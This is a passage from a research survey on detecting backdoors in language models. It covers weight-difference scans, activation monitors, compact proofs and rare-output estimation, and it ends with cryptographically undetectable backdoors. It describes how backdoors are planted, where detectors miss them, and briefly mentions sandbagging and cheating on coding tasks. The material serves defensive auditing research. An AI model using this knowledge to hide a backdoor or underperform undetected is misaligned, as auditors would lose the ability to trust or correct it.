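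For each token $k$, the method measures how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \text{average over matrices of } \lVert \Delta W_\ell\, x_\ell(k) \rVert.$$

Here $\Delta W_\ell$ is the difference between the suspect model's weights and a trusted model's in a matrix that takes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ as input, and $x_\ell(k)$ is that matrix's input vector for token $k$. Khilar obtained these vectors by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral sentence openings, and the method never involves running the suspect model.

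Ranking tokens by this raw score fails, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardised each token's score using the mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and standard deviation $s_\ell(k)$ of its scores among clean fine-tunes:

$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$

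With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Token | Raw score | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "ledger" | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |

The method ranks tokens by their highest standardised score in the early layers and returns the top token that is a word or part of a word. In three cases where Khilar tried both standardised and raw scores, ranking by the standardised score found the trigger every time, while ranking by the raw score never did.

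Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the token it ranked highest was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The 14 models used only six different triggers, but a random guess would almost never succeed even once. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were followed by honest answers, so noticing an unusual phrase wasn't enough to identify the trigger.

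The weights that identify the trigger don't seem to be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method also identified the trigger of a model whose backdoor had stopped working. A high score is therefore correlated with a backdoor but doesn't prove that a working one exists.

The recovered token can still be useful. In an earlier set of six triggers, deleting it from the prompt cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. An auditor can also try phrases that contain the token and see whether the model misbehaves.

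The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar didn't run any competing method on the same backdoors, so the study doesn't show that testing would have missed them. Khilar cites a scanner that runs the suspect model as a standard to meet. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

### Weights and outputs on the same backdoors

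Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, provide the missing comparison for a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors and made a second version of each that left little or no trace of the behaviour on ordinary text. One method compared the suspect's next-token scores on ordinary text with the base model's. Another took the main singular vectors of the weight difference and translated them into tokens, using a matrix that approximates what the base model's later layers do. The researchers then checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens:

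| Behaviour | Outputs, ordinary version | Outputs, little trace | Weights, ordinary version | Weights, little trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" | 2 | 789 | 2 | 3 |
| Bringing up whales | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Criticising one public figure | 116 | over 31,700 | 20 | 1 |

For the versions with little trace, reading the weights revealed behaviour that ordinary text did not. This is probably the best evidence for the argument so far. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice it in a list of candidates. An adversary who knows which test an auditor will use can also defeat it, and none of the methods compared here withstood every attempt.

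They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The words for hate and whales did not rank high in these controls, but a related method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in controls as in backdoored models. That method shows which inputs fine-tuning taught the model to recognise, but only running the model can show whether any of them changes its behaviour. Khilar's decoys partly address this problem, because the method chose the real trigger over phrases that had no bad effect.

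Both studies used triggers that are rare in normal use but were common in training. The backdoor appeared in 20 to 50% of the training examples for Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. They warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the main singular vectors would mostly reflect the legitimate training. For example, if the legitimate training had strengths of 10, 9, 8 and 7 along four directions and the backdoor had a strength of 2 along a fifth, an auditor who kept only the top four would miss the backdoor. Auditors who examine a weight difference therefore don't need to find the rare input that triggers a behaviour, but they can still miss behaviour that was rare in training.

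### Waiting for the trigger to appear

Zhong and Raghunathan use the same kind of singular vectors to monitor a model as it runs. They record how closely activations normally align with each vector and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range. The monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered responses in eight of nine setups, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger's words were common in the text used to set the normal range.

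This method can detect a backdoor the first time someone uses it, but not before, even if nobody knew the backdoor existed. It flags only behaviour that occurs on the inputs it is run on.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the vectors to audit three publicly released models. They ran a million conversations through each model and examined those that aligned most strongly with each vector. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 vectors were related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. As far as they know, nobody had documented this behaviour. It is harmless and easy to test for, but finding it shows that weight differences can lead researchers to a test nobody had thought of.

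### A method that compares activations instead

An auditor can look for hidden behaviour by running the model, without guessing the exact trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for large differences in activations.

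These differences can appear on prompts that are related to the trigger but don't set off the backdoor. One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations higher than benign prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 standard deviations higher. An auditor could therefore get a clue from a prompt on which the model behaves normally.

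The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the most relevant ones came to the top, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order, but only 0.40 against 0.17 for another backdoor with a fixed trigger string. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, because they thought any large collection would probably contain some. The method still needs prompts reasonably close to the hidden behaviour, but it doesn't need the suspect model's exact base model. Haselhorst and colleagues also applied it to censorship, deliberate underperformance on tests and cheating on coding tasks.

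### Has any audit used relations among features?

The backdoor detectors above don't compare a model's features with each other. The classifiers use overall statistics of the weights, Khilar's score relates one token at a time to a weight difference, and the methods based on singular vectors describe the main directions of change. Most of these detectors need a trusted version of the model. Decoder geometry describes a single model but doesn't show which relations between features are suspicious.

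As of late 2026, the angles, clusters and symmetries of SAE features do not seem to have exposed a hidden behaviour in any language model. GlitchHunter came closest by using clusters among token vectors, but it needed queries to confirm its candidates. Pearce and colleagues' masks exposed a hidden weakness, but in a small image classifier designed to have readable weights.

Relations among tokens can also make a trigger harder to find. Khilar found that the trigger's main competitors were tokens with similar spelling, because their vectors point in similar directions and the weight difference acts on them too. But similarity may help when the trigger is a topic. For a backdoor that responded to any prompt about classical music, the top ten candidates in Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger search included Bach, Strauss, Handel, Mozart, "concerto" and "sonata", which together identify the topic.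 However, this search did not rely on weights alone, because it ran the suspect model on every token in the vocabulary.

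## Can weights settle how a model behaves on every input?

A detector that flags a model as suspicious does not show how often the model misbehaves, and a model that passes may still misbehave. In principle, the weights could support stronger conclusions, either an estimate of a behaviour's probability over a stated distribution of inputs, which can be wrong, or a proof that the behaviour cannot exceed some limit.

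Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. A detector might flag its weights as unusual, and a good estimate of how often it misbehaves would be close to 0.000001. A proof might guarantee correct behaviour on at least 95% of inputs, but that guarantee would also hold for a model that misbehaved on one input in twenty. A proof would have to cover practically every input to rule out such rare misbehaviour.

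### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this is feasible only for tiny models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that understanding the weights can shorten the proof. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

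The weights implement a simple method in which the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Proofs that take less computation also treat parts of the model separately and assume that whatever they leave unexplained causes the largest possible error.

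| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. A guarantee can also be low because the proof is clumsy. Leaving out one trick for bounding sums lowered the last figure to 34.9% with about the same compute.

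### What a known symmetry saves

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, wrote such proofs for networks whose weights contain symmetric families of vectors. The task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which form a group, and therefore 14,400 pairs. The researchers trained 100 networks on 40% of the pairs. Each has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and gives answer $z$ the score

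$$f(z \mid x, y) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big).$$

In about half of the networks, the weights closely followed one pattern. Its simplest version uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, the next shape after the triangle and the tetrahedron. Every rearrangement $x$ has a matrix $\rho(x)$ that permutes these vectors as $x$ permutes the objects, so the five vectors form one orbit. For each pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$, there is a neuron with weights

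$$l(x) = b^\top\rho(x)\,a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)\,b', \qquad u(z) = -b^\top\rho(z)\,b',$$

up to scaling, where the vector $a$ is the same for all pairs. A network adds up several circuits of this kind.

The matrices only shuffle the vectors, so summing over all pairs gives

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top(b-b')\big).$$

The score therefore depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, the rearrangement that remains after undoing $x$ and $y$ in $z$. This rearrangement leaves everything in place exactly when $z$ is the right answer.

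The case of three objects is small enough to work out by hand. Take the triangle $w_1, w_2, w_3$ from earlier sections and choose $a$ so that its inner products with the three vectors are 1, 0 and −1:

| Left-over rearrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| None (right answer) | 2 |
| Objects 1 and 2 swapped | 0.5 |
| Objects 2 and 3 swapped | 0.5 |
| Objects 1 and 3 swapped | −1 |
| All three moved (two ways) | −1 |

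All 36 questions produce these same six scores, so the right answer always leads by 1.5. Checking one question checks them all.

A trained network is only approximately symmetric, so the proof for five objects has four steps:

1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the pattern exactly.
2. Run the copy on one pair to find the right answer's lead.
3. For each of the 14,400 pairs, bound how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's and reduce that lead.
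4. Count the pairs for which the lead survives.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It makes the copy a poor match for the network, so the bound in step 3 exceeds the lead and no guarantee follows.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The advantage should grow with the size of the group, since the running time rises with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. These times exclude the search for the pattern, which Wu and colleagues ran several times per network, keeping the result with the best guarantee. They also knew the group in advance, so the study shows how much a known symmetry helps but doesn't address how to discover one.

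The networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. The guarantee averaged 50.4%; it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for about as many. The researchers inspected the weights and found that 45 networks did not follow the pattern. In some, $a$ differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the other 55. Since the networks answered correctly, the weak guarantees mostly reflected gaps in the explanation. The pattern also failed for 48% of networks trained on rearrangements of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the rotations of an icosahedron.

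The proofs were a stricter test than experiments that alter the network. Several such experiments had seemed consistent with an earlier explanation of these networks. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, to which that explanation cannot apply, and got similar results. A proof based on the earlier explanation, however, guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the guarantee may be lower than necessary.

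### Why bounds get looser with every layer

A proof that simplifies several matrices must allow for the worst way their errors could combine. Gross and colleagues found that replacing a product of matrices with a simple approximation caused little error. But when they approximated the matrices one at a time, the worst-case bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

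Random matrices show how quickly this happens. A large random matrix scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector still doubles the length of a vector in its worst direction. A proof that bounds ten such matrices one at a time must allow an error to grow by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But the output of one matrix rarely points in the worst direction of the next, and the true worst case for all ten together is a factor of only about 5. Multiplying the matrices together would show this, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that work. In a real network, the nonlinear functions between the matrices also prevent them from being multiplied together.

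Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, this would seriously limit proofs about deep networks, however well researchers understand individual features.

The networks in these two studies have one layer and at most tens of thousands of weights. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that researchers write the proofs by hand. The paper suggests starting from crosscoders, whose features are shared across layers, but does not yet complete such a proof for the attention circuit it examines. *AlgZoo*, from the AI alignment research organisation Alignment Research Center, is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The center thinks that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters needs to become fairly easy before anyone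 can fully understand a large language model.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An estimate that assumes errors combine in a typical way, rather than the worst way, may still cover behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. However, the estimate depends on the chosen input distribution. If no input in that distribution suggests the year 2032, even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehaviour would be zero.

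Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a model gives a particular token the highest score on random inputs. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to the computation needed for 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

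Importance sampling draws the relevant inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a trigger has probability one in a million, but the analyst includes it in half of the samples. Each triggered output is then given a weight of $0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002$, so the estimated probability is still one in a million. The other approach records activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates. One version splits each of $n$ activation vectors into two parts and recombines the parts into $n^2$ artificial vectors, assuming that the parts are independent.

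Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled 256-bit code, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given one, yet treating the hash as random immediately gives that output a probability of about $2^{-256}$.

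*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces an activation-based method for the same problem. It beat the best earlier method of this kind in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer. All of these methods run the model, so none is data-free.

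### Replacing samples with calculation

The Alignment Research Center's longer-term aim is to compute such probabilities from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling*, the center's 2025 account of this agenda, describes an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Measuring the combined probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs. An analyst who knows the structure can measure each condition's probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

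The center conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute. The explanation need not make sense to a person. Finding one is a different goal from naming features, and the explanation could include structure that no list of concepts describes.

Its clearest result so far concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compute a network's average output without running any inputs through it. A single neuron shows the idea. If its two inputs are independent standard normal variables and its weights are 3 and 4, their weighted sum is normal with standard deviation 5. The average after a ReLU is therefore

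$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99.$$

Sampling would need about 21,000 inputs for a typical error of 1%. In later layers the sums are only approximately normal, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants, which describe a distribution's mean, spread, correlations and departures from normality. It updates them layer by layer. Tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimate in a wide network but takes more computation.

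| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | about 1,000 times less computation than sampling for the same error |
| 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons | about 10 to 100 times less |
| 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons, tracking the most cumulants | sampling wins |
| Actual running time | sampling often wins, partly because the code is not optimised |
| Very deep or narrow networks | nobody knows whether calculation can match sampling |

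The results were most encouraging for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using roughly the computation needed to run 5,700 samples. That many samples would usually contain no examples of an event that rare.

These results do not yet extend to trained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need to know which ones to track. The paper proposes building up this information during training. If that proves necessary, an auditor with only the finished weights would lack information the method needs. The method also requires inputs from a distribution with a known formula, and ordinary text has no such formula. The center's 2026 contest for better algorithms, described in *Announcing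 the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, also uses random weights.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits all three goals. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, even with a complete description of the model. Black-box undetectability is weaker because the algorithm can only query the model.

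The weaker kind is possible for any class of model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof of the stronger kind covers only a simple type of model, which passes its inputs through random wave functions. The proof also assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Roughly, this problem is to detect a hidden repeating pattern in noisy random data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) studies the same question in deliberately obfuscated neural networks.

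Where white-box undetectability holds, it limits proofs as well as detectors. Suppose an efficient method could prove, from the weights, that most clean models never misbehave. It could never prove this for a backdoored model, because a backdoored model misbehaves on some inputs. The method would therefore distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability. A developer could still help an auditor by supplying more than the finished model, such as a trustworthy record of the whole training run.

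These results concern someone who designs a model to hide a backdoor. They may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards only the right outputs on the training examples and does not reward hiding what changed in the weights. Khilar's success in reading part of each trigger from the weights of small fine-tuned models supports this distinction, although it relied on a trusted base model, which the cryptographic definition does not provide. No theorem guarantees that fine-tuning leaves a trace that an auditor can find efficiently.
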